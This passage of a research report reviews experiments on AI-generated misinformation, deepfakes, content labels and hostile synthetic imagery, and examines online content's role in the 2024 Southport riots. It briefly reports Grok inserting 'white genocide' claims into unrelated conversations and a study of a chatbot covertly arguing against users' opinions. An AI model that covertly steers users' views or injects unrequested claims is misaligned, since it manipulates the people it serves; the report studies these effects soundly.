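Whether a story was true mattered much more than whether AI had made it. Among the false stories, the AI versions scored about 0.07 standard deviations higher on belief than the human versions, and 0.02 higher on willingness to share. This is close to the comparison the counterfactual requires, between an AI-made falsehood and the same falsehood made without AI. The small differences suggest that AI makes a false story only slightly more convincing.

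The experiment does not measure how much AI increases the number of false stories or the speed of producing them. GPT-4o started from headlines that people had already chosen, so it did not have to invent a lie that anyone would want to believe. The war is an unusual subject because many Europeans already expect falsehoods about it. The items carried no account names and did not attack a minority. The respondents had volunteered for online panels.

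The pictures may matter more than these averages suggest. For *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) wrote 20 false headlines to match Midjourney pictures and mixed them with 20 true headlines that had real photographs. The headlines covered subjects such as animals, accidents and natural disasters. The 212 participants rated, from 0 to 10, how realistic each picture looked, how strongly it supported its headline, and how much they believed the headline.

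Each extra point of realism went with 0.36 more points of belief in a false headline, and each extra point of evidence with 0.29 more. But participants gave all the ratings themselves, and someone inclined to believe a story about a strange animal may also find its picture more lifelike. The experiment also had no group that read the headlines without pictures. An Irish experiment described by PsyPost presented made-up stories about two leading politicians as text, audio or video. It found that the deepfakes could fool voters but did not clearly work better than text.

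Corrections worked well in the experiment by Guo and colleagues. After participants read that the headlines were false, their average belief in them fell from 4.14 to 2.13. It fell about as much for headlines with realistic pictures as for those with unrealistic ones. But few people had any reason to defend these stories, and the researchers measured the drop straight away. People who already believe that benefit claimants are cheats may not give up a story about them so easily.

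Repetition also makes a picture more believable. Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026), in *Registered report*, showed people a mixture of genuine and AI-made images and later asked them to judge the credibility of those images and some new ones. Participants found the repeated images more credible, whether genuine or AI-made. Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?* adds that the effect was stronger among people who generally rated images as less credible. This may mean that cautious people rely more on familiarity, but it may also be that people who already gave high ratings had less room to raise them.

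Seeing an image repeatedly may therefore make it more convincing. A recommender system that keeps showing someone versions of the same scene, such as a boat full of migrants, could have a similar effect, although Grinfeld and colleagues tested repeated images rather than different versions of a scene.

### When viewers know that it is fake

Synthetic content may do harm even when people recognise it as fake. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a senior Democrat, sympathising with the people who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, attacking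 immigration.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches. Their opinion of the politician fell anyway, most of all among the politician's supporters. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Americans who saw the Pelosi deepfake twice thought even less of her, though they did not find it more believable. The harm had largely faded by the end of the week.

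The 2021 experiment used voice actors and slightly flawed video, so modern deepfakes might fool more people. The result also concerns well-known individuals, and dislike of a politician is not prejudice against a group. Petrova's summary does not rule out that a minority who were fooled accounted for most of the fall in average opinion, even though average belief was low.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a deepfake still influences people who accept that it is fake. In their first experiment, some participants read a warning that the next video was a deepfake, then watched a fictional official called John Carter admit to taking a bribe. A control group watched a similar video in which background noise covered the admission. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty)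 to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 for "impossible to say". The warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40, a large difference (*d* = 0.96). Among the 52 warned participants who agreed that the video was fake, the average was still 0.87, and 28 of them gave its content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

The second experiment, with 275 people, compared a real video with a deepfake, and a specific warning ("this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video") with a general one about the existence of deepfakes. The average ratings of guilt were:

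| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real video | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

Participants in the control group averaged −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed more than half, but not all, of the deepfake's influence. Among participants who accepted that the deepfake was fake, the remaining effect was smaller than in the first experiment (*d* = 0.44, compared with 0.97). The warning also only partly worked in a third experiment, which used an AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

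Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that using a fictional person, Carter, is a problem with the design. Participants learned almost everything they knew about him from the video. Some may have answered as if the question were about the story, in which Carter is guilty. A person who sees a flagged deepfake of a real official has other sources of information and may give the video less weight.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a fictional case with more background. In each of two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a hit-and-run crash, and most then watched a deepfake in which a woman accused a local politician of being the driver. A specific warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt in both experiments (*d* of roughly 0.8 in the first and 0.5 in the second), but warned viewers still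 found him guiltier than people who saw no video. In the second experiment, some participants also heard a voiceover describe the woman as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The description and the warning together removed only about half of the deepfake's effect.

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect and have a plausible explanation for it. When a correction removes the culprit from a story about a crime, it leaves a gap, and people keep using the old explanation if nobody offers another. False stories about a stabbing can fill the same gap when they name a culprit before the police do.

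Participants also trusted the accuser more when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one, although Spearing and colleagues had expected a foreign accent to make her less credible. The researchers suggest that British listeners more easily noticed artificial features in a familiar accent. People may therefore be worse at spotting fake members of groups they rarely meet, though one pair of synthetic voices is not enough to establish that.

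### What labels change

Labels are the usual remedy, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for some content. Their effect depends on what the label tells people and why they believed the content. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans one post each, either without a label or with one of several labels. Each post had an AI image that fact-checkers had already called misleading, such as a picture of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. On average, labels lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second, which the researchers call "relatively modest" effects.

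The effect on belief depended on the label's wording. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, while a label describing the image as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined a mention of AI with a statement that the image could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34. But "AI-generated" on its own did not significantly reduce people's willingness to share the post in either experiment. Wittenberg and colleagues note that this label most closely resembles those used by several large technology companies.

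These experiments took place in late 2023, when fewer people knew about AI images. Participants saw one post rather than a feed, and some said they had not noticed the label. The researchers measured what people said they would share, which may differ from what they actually share.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found no such effect for text. In 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should be able to pay student athletes. One group was told that an expert AI model wrote the message, another that a human policy expert did, and a third saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label changed this shift by only 0.11 points compared with no label, although 94.6% of the people who saw that label believed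 it. The uncertainty range is −1.73 to 1.96 points, so the label might have reduced the messages' effect by up to about a sixth, but probably not more.

The label also did not change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen topics that few people had strong views on, and their label described the AI as an expert. A plain label on a hostile or false message might have a larger effect.

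These results fit together because an "AI-generated" label means that no camera recorded the scene. That is a good reason to stop believing that Trump fought police officers, because the picture was the evidence. It is a much weaker reason to reject an argument about college sport, because the argument does not depend on who wrote it. It is no reason to change one's mind about the Indian picture of a knife-wielding man and weeping cows, since nobody thought it was a photograph. Viewers who find that picture persuasive already believe the accusation about Muslims and beef, which the label does not address.

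The person who kept promoting the SNAP video reasoned in much the same way. The clip was no longer evidence of one woman's fraud, but this person still used it to represent fraud they believed was common. A fact-checker could label the story of the woman in Atlanta false, but would need statistics to answer the wider belief. The AI-generated pictures of migrant boats pose a similar problem, because a viewer who learns that one boat never existed can reply that there are plenty of real ones.

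This explanation of why labels fail is inferred from experiments on other material, and none of them measured how a label affects people's feelings about a minority. Some labels might work in other ways, for instance by making a post embarrassing to share. In Wittenberg and colleagues' first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI, including "Manipulated" and "False", reduced people's willingness to share, though neither of those words quite fits a cartoon.

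To work, a label also has to stay attached to the content. The channel that made the Atlanta clip was open about inventing its content, but the copies on other platforms had no disclaimer. OpenAI told Axios that Sora videos carry visible, moving watermarks.

### Doubt about true pictures

Labels and warnings can also reduce belief in things that are true. In Clark and Lewandowsky's study, a general warning about deepfakes lowered the rating of Carter's guilt from 2.18 to 1.49 among people who had watched a real video (*d* = 0.60). It did not make them more likely to think the video was a deepfake. They seem to have trusted it less without being able to say what was wrong with it, so the researchers advise against general warnings.

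When the researchers put the specific warning on the real video, many participants believed the warning, and the average guilt rating fell to 1.29. This supports a worry about what lawyers and political scientists call the liar's dividend, the advantage a guilty person gains by claiming that genuine footage is fake. Software that mistakenly labels real pictures as AI-generated could give guilty people the same advantage.

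An accurate AI label can mislead too. Stefkovics and Gere cite an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which participants rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. They assumed that AI had produced the whole story. A newspaper that used AI only to tidy up an article about a real attack could therefore lose some readers' trust by labeling it.

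Labels may also affect how people judge unlabeled content. If a platform labels many AI images but misses others, users may assume the unlabeled ones are genuine. Wittenberg and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Spearing and colleagues cite evidence for it, but also studies in which warnings made people doubt everything.

People in some of these experiments were already too sceptical. In Stefkovics and Gere's survey, respondents failed to accept 43% of the true stories as mostly or completely real, and accepted 34% of the false ones. Most news people see is true, so a warning that makes them doubt everything a little more may prevent more accurate beliefs than false ones.

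Some users wrongly decided that journalists had invented Mohammed al-Mohammed. A label identifying the lookalike picture as AI-made might have helped them by explaining why the young man in it did not match the one in the press. A general reminder that AI can fake photographs would have given them another reason to think he did not exist.

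## Whether it changes attitudes towards the groups shown

Researchers have to measure attitudes separately from belief. A person may recognise a picture of menacing migrants as AI-made and still like migrants less after seeing it, while someone who laughs at a montage of Mohammed al-Mohammed in front of the Eiffel Tower may feel no differently about Syrians. Researchers have hardly begun to measure attitudes in this way for hostile synthetic pictures. No published experiment appears to have shown people AI-made images or videos hostile to immigrants, Muslims, Jews, Black people or women and then compared their feelings about that group with those of people who saw something else.

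The closest evidence is about hostile content that people made without AI, a chatbot that argued immigrants do not belong with other Americans, and chatbots that made people friendlier.

### How a hostile picture could raise prejudice

Many hostile pictures appeal to fear. ISD's *The use of generative AI by the German Far Right* (2025) describes AfD images and short videos that depict immigrants as a threat to "native" Germans. Psychologists usually distinguish realistic threats, which are to people's safety, jobs, housing or welfare, from symbolic threats, which are to their values, religion or national identity (Kulic, Clerici and colleagues, *Refugee Characteristics and Public Attitudes*, 2026). An imagined threat can still change how people treat a group, so a picture of an invented crowd on a beach could have as much effect as a picture of a real one.

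Repeated association can change attitudes without causing fear. If a feed keeps showing Muslims with knives, viewers may start to think of knives when they meet a Muslim, even if they believe none of the pictures. The experiment on financial managers in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found a similar effect for a stereotype that involved no hostility. Grinfeld and colleagues found that people judge repeated images more credible, so repetition could strengthen both the association and the belief in it.

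Dehumanisation means seeing people as less than human, as in the Indian pictures of Muslims as snakes in skullcaps. Viewers know these pictures aren't real photographs, but they may still come to care less about harm to people they have learnt to see as vermin. PsyPost's *Neuroimaging study reveals hate speech dulls brains empathy responses* describes a brain-imaging experiment that fits this idea, but its participants were few, young and similar in their politics and education.

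People may also get used to abuse. Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski (2018) tested this in *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization*. In their surveys of 1,007 adults and 682 adolescents, those who often came across hate speech were less sensitive to it and more prejudiced. Surveys like these cannot establish which came first, since prejudiced people may seek out such language and mind it less. So the researchers also ran an experiment in which they repeatedly exposed one group to hate speech. According to ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, this group became less sensitive to it, and less willing than the control group to accept members of minorities in their close surroundings. Only 76 people took part, which is a serious weakness for arithmetical reasons given below.

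People may also come to think hostility is normal. For *Media of Contempt*, Soral, Liu and Bilewicz (2020) asked 1,060 Polish adults where they got their news, and questioned 628 of them again six months later. Compared with people who relied on traditional media, frequent social media users thought anti-Muslim hate speech was more acceptable to others and were more prejudiced against Muslims. Again, people who already disliked Muslims may have preferred social media.

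These routes call for different experiments. One frightening picture might raise fear that a researcher could measure within minutes. Association, desensitisation and a changed sense of what is normal build up over time, so an experiment with a single picture is badly suited to detecting them.

### Hostile content made without AI

The broadest summary of older experiments is *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools earlier studies. Its search covered research up to December 2021 and found 55 studies. Across eight experiments, exposure to hateful content made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative, with an average *d* of 0.41. Across nine, it strengthened negative stereotypes, with an average *d* of 0.28. Exposure did not raise support for hateful content or for political violence.

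The average effect on negative attitudes, 0.41, is close to moderate but very uncertain. The range runs from 0.005 to 0.82, so the true average could be almost nothing or large. For stereotypes, the range includes zero.

A larger meta-analysis, *Media influences on ethnic majority attitudes toward ethnic minorities* (2026), covers 155 articles and about 350,000 respondents, and finds weaker links. Media portrayals of minorities had a weak relationship with majority attitudes, somewhat stronger when the portrayals were negative. The total amount of media people consumed had no relationship with those attitudes. Portrayals mattered when the judgement about the minority came from its own members, but not when it came from the majority. This odd result may be relevant to AI because a generator can invent the minority speaker, as in the clips of synthetic Black women boasting about living on food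 aid. Whether viewers treat such a boast as a minority's judgement of itself is untested.

Experimenters usually write their own texts, often blatant ones, which may partly explain the gap between the two meta-analyses. For *Priming Effects of Emotion-Based Group Stigmatization in the News*, Müller, Ludwig and Freudenthaler instead used 638 real articles mentioning either Turks or Greeks, published by German news sites in 2022. Software scored each article by how close words linked to fear, such as "crime", or to admiration, such as "successful", were to the group's name. Then 2,139 Germans each read one randomly chosen article and answered questions about the group.

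The score made no detectable difference to readers' general sentiment towards the group, their fear of it, their intentions (such as wanting to keep their distance), or their implicit evaluations, inferred from how fast they paired typical names with good and bad words. Readers of more admiring articles did rate the group's qualities slightly better, by 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 101 for each one-unit increase in the score.

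That shift, the one positive result, is also negligible by the standard Müller and colleagues announced, at least for articles one unit apart. They counted effects under 0.1 standard deviations as negligible. On that scale, 0.1 standard deviations is about 2.2 points, and their range of plausible values for the shift (0.08 to 1.34) falls entirely below it. They call the shift nontrivial because it lay outside their zone of negligible effects, but the percentages they publish fit a zone of 0.1 *points*, applied to every scale whatever its length.

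The Mannheim experiment is more realistic than the others in some ways, but its articles are very different from a picture of migrants with knives. Many of them mentioned Turks or Greeks only in passing. The researchers also deliberately left out Syrians and Afghans, the groups that hostile AI images in Germany tend to show, because opinions about them were so polarised that there might be little room for change.

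### The nearest experiments with AI-made material

*Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) comes closest to testing hostile AI content. The researchers had 658 white Americans exchange five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. For one group, they instructed the chatbot to present immigrants from Latin America as separate and perhaps incompatible, and to dwell on language barriers, clashing values and the conflicts these might cause. For the control group, the conversation moved on to technology in daily life.

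The hostile conversations had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Participants were no more likely to see immigrants as a separate group, thought no worse of diversity, and were about as willing to help. The largest difference in the hostile direction was in behaviour. Participants could leave an email address for up to three organisations that help immigrants, and they left an average of 0.17 addresses after the hostile conversation and 0.27 after the one about technology (*d* = −0.13), a difference that could easily arise by chance.

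Judging by the published uncertainty ranges, each of these two groups had about 190 people. An experiment of that size could well miss an effect smaller than about 0.29. The chatbot was also polite. The researchers told it to use arguments and avoid emotional appeals, and participants knew they were talking to software. Videos in a social media feed are usually not limited in these ways.

When the same chatbot argued for a shared American identity, or for being both Latin American and American, people did see immigrants less as a separate group (*d* of about −0.3). This may not mean that AI unites people more easily than it divides them, because the researchers dropped participants who could not say afterwards what the chatbot had mostly talked about. They dropped 2% of the control group and 8% of the hostile group, but about 35% of those who heard about a shared identity. The people who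 remained in that last group may have been the most receptive.

In an experiment, Kulic and colleagues showed 2,000 Italians non-hostile, Midjourney-generated images of asylum seekers. The images varied at random in the people's sex, age, class, religion and ethnicity, and in the setting of their arrival. The researchers then asked about support for asylum and for measures such as language courses. Images with children strongly raised support, and so did images with women. Religion, ethnicity and arrival setting made no significant difference.

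Kulic and colleagues conclude that realistic threat matters more than symbolic threat, but one of their results does not fit this well. Poorer-looking asylum seekers drew more support, although the theory had predicted that natives would fear them as a burden on the state. Sympathy for people in need explains this result better than fear does. The experiment also cannot show how hostile pictures affect opinions of asylum seekers, because it compared one kind of scene with another and had no hostile version.

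Studies of political deepfakes provide evidence about hostility to individual politicians. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed some of 2,085 participants fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a scandal about sex, corruption or prejudice. Videos made with older editing techniques damaged the politician's reputation as much as AI videos did, while text-only fakes did not damage it. This is one of the few direct comparisons between AI and older methods. However, in *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026), an AI video lacked the advantage over written scenarios that the researchers had expected.

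A deepfake that lowers opinions of a person may not lower opinions of that person's group. *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes* reports an experiment with 278 people in which a deepfake lowered opinions of the politician it showed, but lowered opinions of his party only among participants for whom the researchers had tailored it. The fake speech by Sybrand Buma attacked immigration, so it might have changed viewers' attitudes towards immigrants directly, but Petrova reports its effect on Buma's reputation and not on those attitudes.

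Dolan (2026), in *AI can generate images that are just as effective at triggering human emotions*, describes a study suggesting that AI pictures move people about as much as ordinary ones do. If so, researchers can apply the older findings on ordinary pictures to AI ones with some confidence. A synthetic picture of a menacing migrant would then have roughly the same effect as a staged or cropped photograph, and AI's contribution would depend on how many more such pictures people see.

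### AI that makes people friendlier

Experiments that try to reduce prejudice are more common and often larger than those that try to increase it, because researchers can run them ethically. They show whether AI can change people's feelings about a group at all.

Campaigners have long used deep canvassing, in which a volunteer has a long, personal conversation with someone and encourages them to see things from someone else's perspective. It works but takes a lot of labour. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues used a language model for this in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about immigration or, in the control group, about smartphones. Immediately afterwards, the immigration group showed less prejudice (*d* = −0.12) and more support for pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14).

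Attitudes shifted most in conversations where the AI asked about the participant's own experience of immigration, the participant admitted having none, and the AI told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanging information alone did not predict any shift. These comparisons are within the treated group, so the people who opened up may have been readier to change. The pattern resembles how slop works, with one vivid invented case in place of statistics.

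Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of conversation with a language model in *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*. Among 554 people in Britain, a role play that put the participant inside a first-person story raised support for helping refugees by 9.7 points out of 100 more than a chat about everyday life did. Correcting false beliefs about refugees had almost no effect (1.1 points). Among 250 people in Kenya, the role play added 12.6 points, and the corrections also raised support.

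General perceptions of refugees, including how threatening they seemed, are the outcome closest to what this report means by prejudice, and the conversations did not significantly change them in either country. The British estimate for the role play was 3.9 points, with a range from slightly below zero to more than 8, so a real change may have gone undetected. Still, people may become more willing to help a group without liking it more, and hostile content might likewise make them less willing to help before it changes their feelings.

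A similar approach to division between parties is to let people talk to a chatbot playing a typical opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,960 American partisans. In one, Democrats who had spoken with a "Republican" chatbot for ten minutes rated Republicans 29.2 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17.0 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot (*d* = 0.58). In another, 67% of people who had talked to an opponent bot about immigration then chose a conversation with a real opponent over three minutes contemplating their own death, compared with 61% of the control group.

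The chatbots exaggerated the views of the groups they represented. The "Republican" chatbot, for example, expressed less concern about buying green products than real Republicans do. But Democrats had imagined Republicans as even more extreme, so contact with the chatbot improved their view of Republicans. The effect depends on whether a portrayal is more or less extreme than what people already believe. A synthetic migrant in a far-right video is further from the truth than most viewers' own beliefs, so by the same logic, watching it should worsen their view of migrants.

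### How many people an experiment needs

The effect on prejudice that Costello and colleagues found is small, and hostile pictures may have smaller ones. Statisticians call the chance that an experiment will detect a real effect its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two equal groups and the usual 5% threshold for significance:

> people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

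The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because *d* is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

| Effect (*d*) | People per group | Where an effect of that size comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | about 93 | average effect of hate on negative attitudes (Madriaza and colleagues) |
| 0.12 | about 1,090 | AI canvassing on immigration (Costello and colleagues) |
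| 0.05 | about 6,270 | one point on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 20 |

Costello and colleagues had about 554 people per group, which gives a simple comparison of averages roughly a 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 standard deviations.

Very small experiments can also exaggerate effects. If Soral and colleagues split their 76 participants evenly, a difference between the groups would have to be about 0.46 or more to reach significance. If the true effect is 0.12, any significant result from an experiment that size would overstate it at least about fourfold. Journals publish significant results more readily than null ones, which could inflate the estimate from a meta-analysis of small experiments.

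The number of participants needed becomes manageable if researchers also measure each person's attitude beforehand and look at the change. The reduction depends on how stable people's answers are. If the correlation between the earlier and later answers is *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². At *r* = 0.7 this roughly halves it, and an experiment with 1,108 people would have 80% power to detect an effect of *d* = 0.12.

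Even an effect of 0.05 could matter. Suppose warmth towards immigrants follows a bell curve, and only the most hostile 1% of people are willing to harass someone. If a campaign lowers everyone's warmth by 0.05 standard deviations, that share rises to about 1.14%, which is 14,000 more potential harassers among ten million people. This assumes everyone's warmth falls equally, but people who are already very hostile may have little further to go.

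### One exposure in an experiment, many in a feed

Experiments can overstate how much a picture affects attitudes in ordinary life. Participants have to look at a single item on a screen, and the researcher asks them about the group straight afterwards. In a feed, the same picture competes with posts about football and recipes, and most people look at it for a second or less.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler version of this in a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and had 3,160 Americans use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's version subtly argued against each user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular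 payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed it.

The hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used an ordinary version for the eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds. That conversation moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. However, the two conditions differed in more than openness. The open conversation was entirely about the subject, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. The hidden version could mention the subject only in passing, at most once per relevant session, and 40% of the people in that group never came across the subject.

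A chatbot user has to bring up the topic, whereas a feed's recommender system chooses it. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have fixed opinions on it, so their attitudes should be easy to shift. Feelings about Muslims or immigrants may be harder to change.

I calculate from their published figures that adjusting for people's earlier answers cut the uncertainty by more than half, the same reduction they would have got from nearly five times as many participants. If feelings about immigrants are as stable as opinions about basic income, an experiment that made this adjustment could detect an effect of 0.05 with about 1,300 people per group instead of 6,270.

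Single exposures can also understate effects, because they leave out whatever builds up. Velez and colleagues found no build-up in their weekly surveys, but users in the hidden group averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned basic income in eight weeks, which is a thin test of repetition. Build-up depends on how much of one effect survives until the next exposure, and the experiments disagree about that:

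| Experiment | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, prejudice towards undocumented immigrants | *d* = −0.12 | still 2.56 points lower out of 100 after five weeks |
| Bashardoust and colleagues, support for refugees | up to 9.7 points higher | weaker after two weeks, and not significant |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | *d* = 0.46 | *d* = 0.05 after one week, not significant |
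| Velez and colleagues, side test on attitudes to social media | *d* = 0.17 | *d* = 0.10 after three weeks |

Suppose that someone sees one striking hostile picture a week, that each adds 0.05 to their prejudice, and that a constant share of the effect survives from week to week. In the long run the total settles at:

> long-run effect = effect of one exposure ÷ (1 − share that survives each week)

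In one estimate by Lira Luttges and colleagues, about 21% of the warmth they had produced remained after a week. At that rate the long-run effect is 0.06, hardly more than the effect of a single picture. In the side test by Velez and colleagues, about 84% remained each week, which gives a long-run effect of 0.32. The same picture could therefore have a trivial or fairly serious effect, depending on how much of it lasts from week to week, which nobody has measured for hostile images. The formula also assumes that the fiftieth picture has as much effect as the first, but people may tire of them.

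Participants have also seen hostile content before the experiment, and some people in the control group have seen it for years. These experiments therefore measure the effect of one more picture, not of long-term exposure. This is the right comparison for judging a single post, but it can make long-term exposure look harmless.

A better test would follow people's real feeds for months. Adding hostile posts would be hard to defend, but a browser extension could hide hostile AI posts from one group of volunteers whose feeds contain them and leave a second group's feeds unchanged. In a third group, it could replace them with equally hostile posts made without AI, which would isolate what AI adds. The test might still miss some of the harm, because hiding posts may not undo their earlier effects, just as switching off X's algorithm did not undo its effects in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues.

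## From online content to violence and unequal treatment

Researchers cannot ethically run experiments to see whether online content leads to violence, so they have to study events that have already happened. In Britain, the usual example is the rioting that followed three murders in Southport in the summer of 2024.

### The Southport riots

Shortly before noon on 29 July 2024, Axel Rudakubana, who was 17, attacked a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and stabbed three girls to death. That evening the police said the suspect had been born in Cardiff. They could not name him because of his age, and the law on fair trials limited what else they could release.

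By then social media users had given the suspect a false name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and claimed he was a Muslim asylum seeker. Reporters later traced the name to an X post at 16:49. Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news channel, published an article that mixed the name with genuine extracts from police statements. Within an hour, 270 X accounts had mentioned the name in posts with nearly 3 million impressions, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025) describes how the American X account End Wokeness repeated the claim at 19:25, citing Channel3Now. An hour later a childminder in Northampton wrote on X that people could set fire to hotels full of asylum seekers for all she cared. A court later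 jailed her for 31 months.

On Tuesday 30 July the police said that the name, which had appeared in X's trending list and TikTok's suggested searches, was wrong. That evening a crowd attacked Southport's mosque, and more than 50 police officers were injured. On Wednesday there was disorder outside hotels in Manchester and Aldershot. On Thursday 1 August a judge allowed the press to name Rudakubana. On Friday rioters in Sunderland attacked a mosque, and over the weekend the violence spread to many more towns. In Rotherham on Sunday 4 August, a crowd tried to burn a hotel with more than 200 asylum seekers inside.

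The worst violence therefore came after anyone who followed the news could know who the killer was. Perhaps the rioters no longer needed the false story by then, or perhaps the correction came too late to undo the first impression, as Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments on deepfakes would suggest. A second-hand account favours the first explanation. Zara Mohammed, then secretary general of the Muslim Council of Britain, told MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that imams in Liverpool had asked rioters why they were there, and none mentioned Southport.

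AI played little part in the sequence that led to the first riot:

| Part of the sequence | AI involvement |
|---|---|
| The false name and asylum claim on X | none known |
| The Channel3Now article | probable, in putting the text together |
| Reposts by End Wokeness and similar accounts | none known |
| Written calls to attack hotels | none known |
| Messages in closed groups about where to meet | none known |
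| Songs and pictures about chasing Muslims | certain or very likely |

The claim that linked the murders to Muslims and asylum seekers consisted of a typed name and a few words about the person named. The AI-generated songs and images illustrated hostility that was already directed at these groups. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes songs that urged British citizens to "hunt down" groups associated with the killer, and images of white men in Union Jack T-shirts chasing caricatured Muslims. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, later ruled against two images of this kind. Nobody has established how many rioters saw or heard any of this material.

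Channel3Now is the strongest evidence for AI having played a larger role. Researchers at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that someone had set up the site through a provider that advertises AI-written content to people seeking passive income. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* quotes their conclusion that AI-generated misinformation "played a role in injecting divisive falsehoods" into public debate. An analyst whom the committee cites thought software had probably gathered the text automatically, because it mixed real police statements with a false name.

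Both inferences are reasonable, but a provider's advertising does not show how its customer produced a particular article. The analyst's explanation also works only if the false name was already circulating. Stockwell, who co-wrote the Turing Institute report, says that the site originally published the false information, which does not fit the X post at 16:49. The site clearly gave a rumour the look of a news story that End Wokeness could cite. Software may have made that faster and cheaper, though a person could have copied the name into an article in a few minutes. Google told MPs that on 31 July, two days after the article appeared, it stopped the site from earning money through its advertising system.

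### What MPs concluded, and what others claim

After four hearings and more than 80 written submissions, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommender systems that amplified harmful posts, played a key part in driving the violence. Much of that evidence concerns reach. False or unfounded claims about the attacker drew 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. The committee also reports a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion for the false name given to the attacker, about 25 times the population of the United Kingdom. That figure adds up the followers of every account that used the name, so it counts the same people many times and includes people who never saw the posts.

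The impressions are a better measure, but they run to the end of the riots, so they include views of posts that the riots prompted. The committee's finding that posts about migrants tripled has the same problem. Some of that increase probably helped bring people onto the streets, and some of it was people discussing what had happened there, but the totals don't show how much of the increase each accounts for.

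Some of the MPs' witnesses were more careful. Kelly Chequer, the deputy leader of Sunderland's council, said that false information had "fomented the unrest, but it would be wrong to think it actually caused" it, because the causes in her city were complex and older than the riots. She also said that false dates and meeting places on social media had left the police and the council unable to plan.

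The evidence on AI was thin. The committee says in its introduction that generative AI was used to spread misleading content and to raise the profile of certain posts. Its chapter on AI covers the riots in one paragraph, based on three written submissions, the two images the Oversight Board ruled on, and the analyst's opinion of Channel3Now. The next paragraph is about future crises, and MPs were mostly worried about what cheap and convincing fakes could do in them.

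CREST (2026), a British research centre on security threats, summarises a talk by Stephen Campbell of the DISARM Foundation, which works against disinformation. He used Southport as a case study to argue that disinformation amplified by algorithms and AI has become "a primary accelerant" of civil unrest. Stockwell counts at least 14 later crises in which AI-related falsehoods contributed to confusion, conspiracy theories and real-world harm.

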